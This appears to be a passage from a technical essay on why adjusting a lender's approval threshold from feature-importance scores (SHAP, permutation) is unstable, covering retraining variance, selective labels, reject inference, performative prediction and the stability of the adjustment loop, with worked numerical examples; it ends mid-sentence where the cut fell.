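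The paper's opening example resembles the invented lender. Income and debt-to-income are often strongly correlated in lending data, and Caraker and colleagues say that over 20 retrainings SHAP could rank income first about half the time and debt-to-income first the other half. Their own tests on credit data found less instability. In a simulated dataset where the two features had a correlation of 0.99, their order reversed only 8% of the time. In records of 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, they found no unstable pairs.

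Two features trade places in an importance ranking only if they are both correlated and about equally important. In the Lending Club data, a borrower's age was correlated with the length of their credit history but contributed three times as much to the predictions. The clearest real case of instability came from medicine, where two measurements of the same tumours had a correlation of 0.98 and changed order 48% of the time.

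To find out how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one correlated pair of features appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models, though the features in that pair may hardly matter. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could qualify. An unstable pair turned up in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more.

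The true figure could be higher or lower than 68%. Caraker and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound because 20 models are too few to catch many borderline cases, but small samples also produce false positives. They calculate that a pair whose true rate is 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the 10% line. A dataset with 20 such pairs, if they varied independently, would have a 79% chance of being counted as unstable.

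In a further test, the researchers retrained a model 50 times in succession, which is closer to what a lender would do. They started with synthetic data in which related features had a correlation of 0.9 and added 5% noise each round. They tracked the rank correlation of the importances, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. It fell from 1.0 in the first round to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, then rose to 0.42 by round 50.

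That is a large change, but the accumulating noise also altered the data, so the test does not isolate the effect of retraining. The researchers attribute the recovery to the noise levelling off. They report only one such sequence, so chance could also explain much of the rise and fall.

A lender could not eliminate this instability by fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. XGBoost gives identical results every time it trains on the same data without random sampling, but monthly retraining uses new data. When the researchers fixed the seed and trained 50 models on different samples of the same data, 45 pairs of features were still unstable, compared with 67 when they varied only the seed.

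### Averaging over many models

The proposed remedy is to stop reading importances from a single model. The lender would train *M* models independently, for example with different seeds, and average them:

averaged importance of *j* = (1/*M*) × Σ importance of *j* in model *i*

The lender can still use one model to score applicants, so the averaging doesn't change anyone's estimate. Caraker and colleagues, who call the method DASH, recommend at least 25 models. This takes little computing time for a dataset of ordinary size. Their full check of 500 features with 20 models took two and a half minutes.

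The number of models needed depends on how close two features are. If Δ is the true gap between their average importances and σ is the typical variation in that gap between models, then getting the order right 95% of the time takes about

*M* = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

The formula gives 11 models for a gap half as large as the variation, and about 120 for the two tumour measurements, whose gap was only 0.15 times the variation. With 25 models, that pair still changed order 29.8% of the time. The paper reports no reversals with 50, but the researchers trained only 50 models for this test, so each average probably used the same full set and could not have differed. Results on credit data were better. In the German Credit dataset, averaging 25 models cut one pair's reversal rate from 40% to zero. In Taiwanese credit card data, correlated pairs reversed 4% of the time on average, though two monthly bill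 amounts still reversed 16% of the time.

If two features are equally important, Δ is zero and no number of models can put them in a reliable order. In practice their averages will still differ slightly, so engineers treat the features as tied when the gap is less than 1.96 times its standard error. This keeps the ranking stable and avoids reporting a difference that doesn't exist, but it leaves tied features unordered.

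Ties affect the two kinds of threshold rule differently. The smooth formula uses the importance score itself, so it needs no special case for ties. If the two debt features split the importance equally on average, *I* is 0.25, which equals the reset target, and the cut-off stays at 0.80. The step rule depends on whether debt-to-income ranks first, so it needs a separate provision for ties.

Other evidence supports averaging, with some limits. In *First-Mover Bias*, Caraker and colleagues measured stability as the average rank correlation between repeated runs. Averaging raised it from 0.376 to 0.925 on the tumour data and from 0.840 to 0.964 on data about superconducting materials. On Californian housing data it rose only from 0.969 to 0.978, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, plain averaging over different seeds and the researchers'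 more elaborate method both reached about 0.977.

The researchers also trained one very large model with about 15,000 trees, as many as the averaged models had in total. At a correlation of 0.95, its stability was 0.927, compared with 0.977 for averaging, and they take this as evidence that building trees in sequence causes the instability. It is good evidence for part of the gap, but not all of it, because the large model was already less stable when the features were uncorrelated (0.955 against 0.973), where first-mover bias should hardly arise. The large model also predicted less accurately throughout, so some of its instability may come from a poor fit. At the least, the result is a reason for a lender not to try to stabilize its importances by training a bigger model.

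Averaging does much less to reduce variation that comes from the data. Caraker and colleagues combined seven random datasets with seven training seeds and measured how much each contributed to the variation. Averaging reduced the variation due to model choice by 86% and the variation due to data by 31%. A lender that retrains each month on a fresh set of borrowers would still see its importances change even if it averaged them.

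Even a perfectly steady average would depend on which other features are in the model. When the lender adds monthly payments, the average share of debt-to-income falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If the target stays at 0.5, the rule raises the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.925, though no applicant has become safer. Like the exact importances, the averaged ones would also give no information about the recession.

### How much scores vary in practice

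Importances can differ even between two calculations on the same trained model. Many SHAP programs estimate their values from random samples because an exact calculation would take too long. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the calculation five times for each case without changing the model. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a set of consumer credit records, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On German Credit and a diabetes dataset, though, the most common top feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

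These figures concern explanations of individual cases, so they bear more on the reasons lenders give declined applicants than on a threshold rule. Averaging over many cases cancels much of the noise. When Caraker and colleagues recomputed the overall importances of one neural network 20 times, 11% of feature pairs were unstable, and a larger background sample reduced this to 4%. When they retrained the network each time, 87% were unstable. Retraining is therefore likely to be a bigger problem for a lender's rule than noise in computing the importances.

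Replacing the random background cases with a few typical ones, chosen by a clustering method, reduces the sampling noise but slightly changes what the explanations measure. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree much better. On Give Me Some Credit, however, between 78% and 90% of the resulting explanations had a top three that differed from the full-data version by more than the study's benchmark.

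Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models predicted default almost equally well, but some features kept a more consistent rank across models than others, and this consistency was related to the feature's importance.

Balfaqih and Arief also varied which freight records their models trained on and compared the five most important features from each pair of runs. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for random forests, which means that two runs usually shared four or all five features. For a small neural network it was only 0.38. Lists from different types of model overlapped by 0.44, although the models' accuracies were within four percentage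 points of each other. A lender that switched from one type of model to another could therefore change its thresholds a lot without any new information about its borrowers.

Despite these disagreements, the importances did identify inputs that each model used. Replacing the top five features with neutral values changed the freight models' predictions by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for five features picked at random. The disagreements reflect real differences in which inputs the models used.

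Stable rankings also occur in other fields. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports an average rank correlation across seeds of 0.990 for random forests trained on elite football data, and 0.909 for neural networks. If debt-to-income is a leading feature with no close substitute, a lender using tree models can probably expect its rank to hold from one seed to the next.

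Most of these studies report little besides rank, but the smooth rule responds to the size of an importance. With a gain of 0.5, a change of 0.02 in *I* moves the limit by 0.01, which affects one applicant in a hundred even if every feature keeps its rank. Responding to size is sometimes an advantage, though. Hwang and colleagues found many changes of rank where the importances had barely moved, because several features were almost equally important. A smooth rule would hardly react to those changes, whereas a step rule could move the limit by its full 0.10. Correlated features are harder for both rules, since their importances can change in size as well as in rank.

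### Importances as an alarm

Someone who accepts all this might still defend using importances as an alarm. A sudden change in how much a model relies on debt-to-income could be a sign that the borrowers or the data have changed. A person would then investigate, and the threshold would stay where it was until they had finished. The alarm would be useful even if it didn't indicate the right cut-off, and it could go off long before enough loans had defaulted to show whether the threshold should move.

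There is some evidence that importance scores can show where to move a threshold. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) found that changes in SHAP values on new cases can reveal more than changes in the inputs or the predictions alone. That makes sense because a shift in an input the model ignores doesn't affect its predictions, and SHAP values give that input no weight.

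*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar link in biology. The researchers trained models to predict the results of experiments that reduce the activity of chosen genes. A model trained on one type of human cell worked fairly well on another, with a rank correlation of 0.40 between predictions and results. A model trained on measurements from day 2 failed on measurements from day 7, where the correlation was 0.01. Feature importances stayed fairly stable between the cell types but changed sharply between the days, so an alarm based on them would have flagged the failure. But one success and one failure in a single field are far too few to show how often such an alarm would be right.

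The recession is a harder test, and the alarm would miss it. New applicants' debts and card use look the same as before, so the lender's existing model produces the same SHAP values. The 2025 monitoring study acknowledges that its method cannot predict a loss of accuracy or detect a change in how features relate to outcomes, because such a change leaves the inputs and the model as they were. Retraining the model would let the lender notice a steeper relation between debt and default, but not a general rise in risk. Meanwhile, the overall default rate at a cut-off of 0.80 would climb from 16.4% to 20.4%, which any lender tracking its losses would eventually see.

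An alarm can also miss changes in the applicants. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to the inputs of random forests and boosted trees, using datasets that included German Credit and American criminal justice records. Accuracy fell, but the features with the highest SHAP importances sometimes stayed the same. In some cases false positives became more common among legally protected groups without any unusual change in the importances. Some of the noise was deliberately severe, so the results show that the alarm can fail, but not how often it would in ordinary lending.

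Zafar and colleagues suggest a system that combines several checks: it compares the leading features and their order, tests whether the inputs as a whole have shifted, and estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. If any check fails, someone audits the model. This should catch more problems, but it will also produce more false alarms. If four independent checks each had a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, at least one would go off by mistake in 19% of months, or about twice a year.

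Averaging *I* over several models reduces false alarms. Suppose *I* typically varies by 0.04 between models trained on the same data. The month-to-month difference between single models would vary by about 0.057 through chance alone, so a real rise from 0.50 to 0.56 would be impossible to pick out. If the lender averages *I* over 25 models each month, the chance variation falls to about 0.011, and the same rise is about five times that size. The actual improvement would be smaller because each month's borrowers also differ by chance. The lender would also have to allow for changes in importance caused by its own last move of the cut-off.

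A rise that passes this test still doesn't show which way to move the cut-off. With *I* at 0.56, the right cut-off was slightly lower than before in the table but slightly higher in the recession. To tell the two situations apart, the investigator needs to know how many borrowers near the limit are defaulting and what each default costs. A lender that has those figures can calculate the cut-off from them directly.

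## How does the policy change the data the next model learns from?

Some of the month-to-month movement in *I* comes from the lender's own cut-off, which determines whose outcomes reach the next model. Declining people because of a feature makes that feature look less important. Checking some cases more closely than others, by contrast, makes the feature used to select them look more important. Intervening to prevent a bad outcome usually makes the warning sign look less important, though a strong enough intervention can partly reverse the fall.

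### A rule that hides its own evidence

Among the lender's loans, *x* runs only from 0 to *c*, not over the full range that made the two features equally important. A feature spread evenly over a range of width *c* has a variance of *c*²/12. Debt-to-income therefore explains 0.16² × *c*²/12 of the variance in risk, while card utilisation still explains 0.16²/12. The share belonging to debt-to-income is

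*I* = *c*² / (*c*² + 1)

This is the share under impurity importance and the difference form of permutation importance. Mean absolute SHAP values grow with the width of the range rather than its square, so the share under SHAP is *c*/(*c* + 1).

| Cut-off | *I*, impurity or permutation | *I*, SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (everyone approved) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
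| 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The borrowers are the same in every row, and the same increase in debt always adds the same risk. Debt-to-income looks less important because the lender has already rejected the applicants with the highest ratios. With the target and the gain both at 0.5, an *I* of 0.39 moves the cut-off from 0.80 to about 0.86. Starting from 0.60, the rule would move the cut-off to 0.72, although the costs given earlier put the right cut-off at 0.625.

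The lender could allow for this by lowering the target to 0.39 at a cut-off of 0.80. That is easy here because the features are independent and evenly spread. If people with high debts also tended to have heavily used cards, declining them would narrow the range of card utilisation too, and the lender would have to estimate both effects.

The importances also depend on which cases the software uses to compute them. Suppose it trains the model on approved loans but averages the SHAP values over all applicants. A linear model extends its line past the cut-off, so *I* stays at 0.50. A tree model can't, so it gives everyone above 0.80 the same contribution from debt as a borrower at 0.80, and *I* is 0.48. With a cut-off of 0.40, *I* for a tree model is 0.29 whether the software averages over all applicants or only approved loans.

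A narrow range also makes the estimates noisier. With the same number of loans, the margin of error on the debt coefficient is two and a half times as wide at a cut-off of 0.40 as it would be if the lender approved everyone.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the general problem, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. The defendants with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, which makes it hard to tell whether a model would have made better decisions than the judges.

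Their method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The researchers start with the defendants a lenient judge released and remove those the model ranks as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. They then compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with how many of those the stricter judge released did. The comparison is fair if the judges had similar caseloads.

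Contraction only removes people from a group whose outcomes are known, and the lender can do the same. From loans made at a cut-off of 0.80, it can work out what a cut-off of 0.70 would have earned by leaving out the loans above 0.70. It can't do this for a cut-off of 0.90, because it made no loans between 0.80 and 0.90. The lender will therefore eventually see the losses if its cut-off is too loose, but if the cut-off is too tight, it won't find out that it turned away good customers.

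Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it under-represents. This requires everyone to have had some chance of being in the sample, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that selective labels rarely meet that condition. The lender's data don't meet it, because an applicant with *x* = 0.9 has no chance of a loan, so the sample contains no such applicants to give more weight to.

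### Guessing how rejected applicants would have done

Lenders have long tried to fill this gap with *reject inference*, estimating how declined applicants would have repaid. In one simple version, the lender trains a model on approved loans and uses it to score the rejected applicants. It labels those above a risk threshold as defaulters and the rest as good customers, then trains a new model on all applicants. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025) point out in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* that traditional methods often assume that what holds for accepted applicants also holds for rejected ones, though the two groups may differ.

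How reasonable that is depends on why the outcomes are missing. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard distinction between outcomes that are *missing at random* and those that are *missing not at random*. Outcomes are missing at random if the decision to decline depended only on information the model also has, and missing not at random if it depended on something else related to repayment.

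The invented lender has the easier problem, because it declines people on *x* alone and *x* is one of the model's inputs. Training a linear model on approved loans will give the right coefficients, and its predictions for rejected applicants will be good as long as the same linear relationship holds above the cut-off. The lender has to assume that it does, because even a million loans below 0.80 would not reveal a jump in risk at *x* = 0.85.

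Now suppose that a loan officer also turns down applicants who give evasive answers, and nobody records the answers. At the same level of debt and card use, approved applicants are then safer than declined ones, so a model trained on the approved applicants will underestimate the risk of the declined ones. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who reject an applicant because of a court judgment that the model doesn't take into account. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same point about judges who know more about a defendant than is recorded in the data.

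Lenders can try to allow for the difference with a method called parceling. They divide rejected applicants into bands by score and assume a higher default rate in each band than they saw among approved borrowers with similar scores. This works if they guess the right increase, but they can't determine it from the approved loans.

A more ambitious correction needs a *shadow variable*, a feature that predicts the outcome but has no separate influence on who gets approved. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either. Shadow variables are generally hard to find because a bank trying to predict default will put any feature that predicts it into the score, and the feature then influences approval.

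Tests of reject inference are often weak because researchers check the new model only on approved loans, although it will have to score all applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues had a better test because their data came from a lender that had approved some loans at random. Their method, which infers labels for only some of the rejected applicants, beat the alternatives they tried, but they concluded that reject inference is difficult and has only modest potential to improve scoring.

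They had more success measuring how good a model is. Tests on approved loans overstate a model's quality, because those applicants are the ones it already rated as safe. Using a corrected measure to decide how many people to accept raised profit by about 8% in their experiments. This is encouraging for threshold rules, because the threshold determines how many people are accepted.

The method that Ribeiro and Raimundo propose labels rejected applicants more conservatively, concentrating on those who are not outliers. A later account, *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, reports a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and performance on measures designed for reject inference.

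Reject inference is a poor way to repair *I*, whatever its value for scoring. If the lender fills in the missing outcomes with the current model's predictions, the data cover the full range of *x* again and *I* moves back towards 0.5. But above the cut-off, the importance comes from the model's assumptions about debt rather than from borrowers' behaviour.

### Problems found where people look

A loan default is recorded whether or not anyone was monitoring the borrower, but many other bad outcomes, including some software faults, frauds and crimes, enter the data only if somebody looks for them. A policy that determines where people look therefore affects which of these outcomes the next model learns from.

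Suppose a company approves small code changes automatically and sends large ones to a reviewer, and 10% of changes contain a fault regardless of size. Reviewers find 80% of the faults in the changes they check, but only 20% of the faults in unchecked changes are ever found. The company will therefore record faults in 8% of large changes and 2% of small ones. A model trained on those records will rely on size to predict faults, even though the two are unrelated.

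More checking can make size look even more important. If the company reviews the largest 20% of changes, size explains 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.06² = 0.00058 of the variance in recorded faults. If it tightens the limit and reviews 40%, the figure rises by half, to 0.00086. An adjustment rule would respond to the increase by tightening the limit again. The figure peaks when the company reviews half of all changes, then falls as the reviewed and unreviewed groups become uneven in size again.

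Medical researchers have known a version of this problem as *verification bias* since the 1980s. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, doctors decide whom to test based partly on a patient's characteristics and partly on available resources. Uneven testing can systematically bias the labels, because a patient with an undetected disease can look healthy in the records.

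The best-known analysis of such a loop is *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), which models one officer and two areas, A and B. Crime records are represented by balls in an urn, red for A and black for B, and the proportion of each colour is the system's estimate of where crime happens. Each day the system draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the system adds another ball of the same colour.

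If the areas have equal crime rates, the urn settles at a random split, with odds that depend on the starting balls. Starting with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, including very uneven ones. If the rates differ at all, the share of balls for the area with the higher rate approaches 100% in the long run. Suppose crime turns up on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. When the urn is evenly split, B supplies 0.11/0.21 = 52.4% of the new balls. Once B has 52.4% of the balls, it supplies 54.8% of the new ones, and its expected share keeps rising.

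The takeover can be extremely slow, however. Ignoring chance, the number of B's records grows as the number of A's raised to the power 1.1. Starting from an even split, B would hold two thirds of the records only after A's had grown to about a thousand times their initial number, and 90% only after they had grown to about 3.5 billion times that number. The eventual takeover is alarming, but with rates this close the theorem gives no reason to expect it within anyone's lifetime.

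The feedback loop develops faster when the areas' crime rates differ more and when the model discards old data sooner. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimated drug offences of 3.69 and 2.82 a day and giving each ball in their urn model a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Police deployed in proportion to crime would have gone to the first area 56.7% of the time. Over 1,000 simulated days, the system moved towards sending them there every time.

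Crimes reported by residents reduce the problem, because people can report a crime whether or not police are nearby. When the researchers gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the error shrank but did not disappear. By their formula, the first area's share is then about 60%, close to the correct figure. This result generously assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas.

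They propose discarding records in proportion to how often police visit. Suppose the officer spends 90 days out of 100 in A and 10 in B. At the rates above, the officer finds 9 crimes in A and 1.1 in B on average. The system then drops 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves 0.9 and 0.99, the same 10-to-11 ratio as the true rates. It could instead keep every record and divide each area's count by its share of visits, which gives 10 and 11.

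The correction worked in Ensign and colleagues' urn simulations. They also applied it to PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program. PredPol's predictions had varied wildly between runs, but afterwards they fluctuated noisily around the correct proportion. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if police find crime more easily in some areas than in others.

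The software company could use the same method by dividing the number of faults it finds in each group of changes by the chance that a change in that group was reviewed. It would need to review a few small changes, because a group that nobody checks has no review data to reweight. It would also have to exclude faults found without a review, or treat them separately.

### Warnings that prevent the outcome

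Sometimes the policy changes what happens to people, not just what gets recorded. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from American schools. Some districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, those students graduate, and the warning signs then look harmless in the data.

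Hospitals face the same difficulty. Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated it with records of 130,000 critical care admissions from two institutions, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. The researchers simulated doctors acting on the predictions and then examined how models performed on, or after learning from, the altered records. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three situations:

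- When the hospital retrained a mortality model once after using it, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, meaning its ability to leave patients who were not in danger unflagged.
- When the hospital used a kidney model and then built a new mortality model, the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- When the hospital used both models at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

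The loss in the second situation is more surprising because the new mortality model had never influenced anyone's care. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that preventing one condition can also prevent a death that would have followed from it. A lender could have the same problem if its collections team used one model and its approvals team trained another on the resulting loans.

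These are simulations, so the size of the losses depends on how often the simulated doctors acted and how well the treatment worked. The problem could also arise in real systems, such as SPARRA, a score Scotland's health service uses to predict emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that family doctors could already see version 3 of the score, and might have acted on it, while researchers were developing version 4.

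Suppose the lender keeps its cut-off at 0.80 and offers a payment plan to borrowers with *x* above 0.6, which lowers their chance of default by six percentage points. If the model's inputs don't include the plan, debt-to-income's share of the explained variance falls from 0.39 to 0.22. The adjustment rule then raises the cut-off to 0.94. The newly admitted borrowers would default 17.9% of the time with the plan and 23.9% without it. Since the lender breaks even at a 20% default rate, raising the cut-off makes money (before the cost of the plan) only if the new borrowers are also offered the plan.

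A stronger plan would partly restore the importance but change its meaning. If the plan cut defaults by ten percentage points, the share would be 0.28. Borrowers just above 0.6 would default half as often as those just below, so the model would associate crossing that line with lower risk.

Later medical work has focused on how this feedback makes measured accuracy misleading. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The models that lead to the most effective treatment may therefore look the least accurate.

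The policy can also make a feature look more important. In another example, doctors withhold a form of life support from patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The model gives one group of transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't receive it, and they die. After retraining, the prediction for that group is 0%, and the original model seems to have been right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after deployment while harming patients, and that a fall in its ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign of benefit.

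Similarly, low credit scores can help cause the defaults they predict. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) compared American consumers on either side of a 14-day cut-off that affects whether a further credit inquiry counts towards their score. An extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. It made no difference to defaults among people with clean records, but among people with earlier negative marks, defaults over the next two years rose by 3.2 percentage points. For that group, at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default was self-fulfilling.

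### Policy-caused change and outside drift

Borrowers and markets also change for reasons unrelated to the lender. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call such changes exogenous and give the ageing of a hospital's population as an example. Changes caused by a model's own use are endogenous. Either kind can alter the mix of cases or the relation between features and outcomes.

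A drift alarm detects that something has changed but not why. Suppose the lender starts by approving everyone, so that *I* is 0.50, and *I* later drops to 0.39. At least four different events would produce exactly that figure. The last column gives the most profitable cut-off in each case, at the costs used earlier.

| What happened | Origin | *I* | Right cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender began declining applicants above 0.80 | Policy | 0.39 | 0.625 |
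| A rival attracted every applicant above 0.80 | Outside | 0.39 | 0.625 |
| Debt became less risky (coefficient 0.128) | Outside | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Card utilisation became riskier (coefficient 0.20) | Outside | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The lender can tell the top two rows apart by checking whether its applications still include people above 0.80. It also knows when it changed its cut-off. Selection is therefore the easiest policy effect to identify, as long as the lender keeps records of everyone who applies.

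When the relation between debt and default changes, it is hard to tell whether the lender's actions caused it. If payment plans prevent defaults, the data can look the same as if economic conditions had made debt safer. Mount Sinai quotes Vaid as recommending that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected. This tracking is necessary, but comparing those patients with the others would still be misleading, because the model selected them for being at higher risk.

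Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, therefore assign predictions at random and compare the outcomes. The lender's version would be to choose at random which borrowers above 0.6 are offered the plan. For two groups with bad-outcome rates of α₀ and α₁, they give the number of cases needed in each group as

*N* = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

Borrowers between 0.6 and 0.8 default 21.2% of the time without the plan and 15.2% with it, so the formula gives about 320 borrowers in each group. But with groups that size, the expected difference only just reaches the level the test requires, so the lender would miss a real effect about half the time. To detect the effect four times in five, the lender would need roughly 650 in each group.

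Small effects take many more borrowers to detect. If the plan lowered defaults from 20% to 18%, the formula would require nearly 3,000 borrowers in each group. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for effects too small to detect with the cases available, and a small lender could go years without enough cases to detect such an effect.

A policy can also change who applies. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for this. The test divides a feature's range into blocks and gives every case in a block the same prediction, whatever the model's estimate. After a set number of cases, it swaps the predictions around. If cases of a certain kind become more or less common depending on the prediction they receive, the predictions are causing the change, because an outside trend would not normally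 follow the swaps.

The researchers tested this method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. It detected strong effects well but often missed weak ones when the swaps came quickly. When there was no effect, it still raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, even though they had set the test at a 1% significance level. They describe the results as promising, but an alarm would need confirming before anyone moved a threshold. A lender using the method would also have to approve and decline some applicants according to the pattern rather than their risk, and accept the losses.

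## When does the loop settle, swing or run away?

A lender that knows how its policy changes the data still has to work out what happens as the adjustment rule repeatedly reacts to those changes. For the invented lender, whether the loop settles, swings or runs away depends mostly on the gain and on how long outcomes take to arrive.

Suppose the lender starts by approving everyone, so *c* = 1, and then applies

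next *c* = *c* − *k* × (*I* − 0.30)

Here *I* is *c*²/(*c*² + 1), debt-to-income's share of importance after the lender has declined everyone above *c*. The earlier target of 0.50 doesn't work, because *I* reaches 0.50 only when *c* is 1. A lender with that target would drift back to approving everyone.

### How far to move each time

The table shows the cut-off over the first five rounds at four gains. Raising the cut-off above 1 would have no further effect, so the rule caps it at 1.

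| Round | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

With a gain of 1, the cut-off falls to about 0.655 and stays there. With a gain of 2, it overshoots slightly and then settles at the same place. With a gain of 3, it swings widely, and the swings shrink slowly. With a gain of 4, the swings never shrink. The lender alternates between approving everyone and approving a fifth of applicants, even though the applicants never change.

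The limit between settling and swinging comes from a short calculation. Near 0.655, raising the cut-off by a small amount *d* raises *I* by about 0.64 × *d*. The rule then lowers the cut-off by *k* × 0.64 × *d*, so the distance from the resting point becomes

next distance = (1 − 0.64*k*) × *d*

The distance shrinks only if the number in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires a gain between 0 and about 3.1. At a gain of 1, each round leaves 36% of the distance. Just past 3.1, the cut-off swings permanently between two values, and the swing widens as the gain rises. At a gain of 5, the cut-off drops from 1 to 0 in one round. The lender then makes no loans and has no new data to train on.

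### Where the cut-off comes to rest

The cut-off stops moving when *I* equals the target *T*, which happens at

resting *c* = √(*T* / (1 − *T*))

For a target of 0.30, the formula puts the resting point at a cut-off of 0.655. Ordinary lending at that cut-off earns $31.18 per applicant, close to the maximum of $31.25 at a cut-off of 0.625. But the formula contains no default rate, profit or loss, so the near match comes from the choice of target. A target of 0.20 would put the resting point at 0.50, and a target of 0.40 would put it at 0.82. Switching from impurity importance to SHAP with the target still at 0.30 would move it to 0.43.

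In the recession described earlier, the cut-off stays at 0.655, and the lender earns $4.99 per applicant instead of the $11.25 it could earn. A loop can therefore settle at the wrong cut-off, and an engineer who watched only the cut-off would see nothing unusual.

The loop responds when the relative weight of the two features changes, but repeated adjustment can make a move in the wrong direction much larger. If the coefficient on card utilisation halves to 0.08, the most profitable cut-off rises to 0.875, but the rule keeps tightening the cut-off until it settles at 0.327. The lender's profit per applicant falls from $57 at the old cut-off to $37 at 0.327.

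The same change halves the largest safe gain, from 3.1 to about 1.6, because *I* now responds twice as strongly to the cut-off. If a lender's loop had settled with a gain of 2, *I* would now jump to 0.63. The rule would then move the cut-off from 0.655 to below zero in one round, and the lender would refuse everybody. So a gain that tested safe on last year's borrowers may not be safe for this year's.

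### Loops that depend on where they start

The one-limit lender reaches 0.655 from any sensible starting point, but this is no longer true if it adds a second limit, *d*, on card utilisation. Debt-to-income's share then becomes *c*²/(*c*² + *d*²). If the target share is 0.50 for each feature, then whenever one share is too high, the other is too low by the same amount. If the rule also adjusts both limits with the same gain, it tightens one exactly as much as it loosens the other, so the sum *c* + *d* never changes.

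If the limits start at 0.9 and 0.7, they both settle at 0.8, and the lender approves 64% of applicants. If they start at 0.7 and 0.5, they both settle at 0.6, and it approves 36%. The importances are on target in both cases. An applicant with *x* = 0.7 and *z* = 0.3 gets a loan in the first case but not in the second, only because the starting limits differ.

Control engineers call this kind of rule *integral action* because the setting at any moment is the sum of all past errors. *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles* (2018) shows that such a controller can hold a group to its target while the amount one member receives depends on the controller's initial state. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (2022) applies the same warning to AI decision systems, and notes that yes-or-no outcomes, such as approved or denied credit, are hard to fit into the smooth models that have the strongest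 guarantees.

When checking creates the evidence, a loop can run away at any gain. For example, the software company finds more faults in large code changes only because it reviews them. If it reviews a share *r* of changes, size explains *r*(1 − *r*) × 0.0036 of the variance in recorded faults. Suppose a rule tightens the size limit whenever this figure exceeds 0.000756, its value when the company reviews 30% of changes. At 31%, the figure is slightly too high, so the company reviews more changes, which raises the figure again. With a small gain, this continues until the company reviews 70% of changes. If it had started at 29%, the rule would have loosened the limit until the company reviewed nothing. Neither result is justified, because size is unrelated to faults in this example.

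### Slow outcomes

So far each model has learned from loans made under the current cut-off. Real borrowers take months to default. If rounds are monthly and outcomes arrive 12 rounds late, the newest model learns from loans made under the cut-off of a year ago, and the distance from the resting point follows

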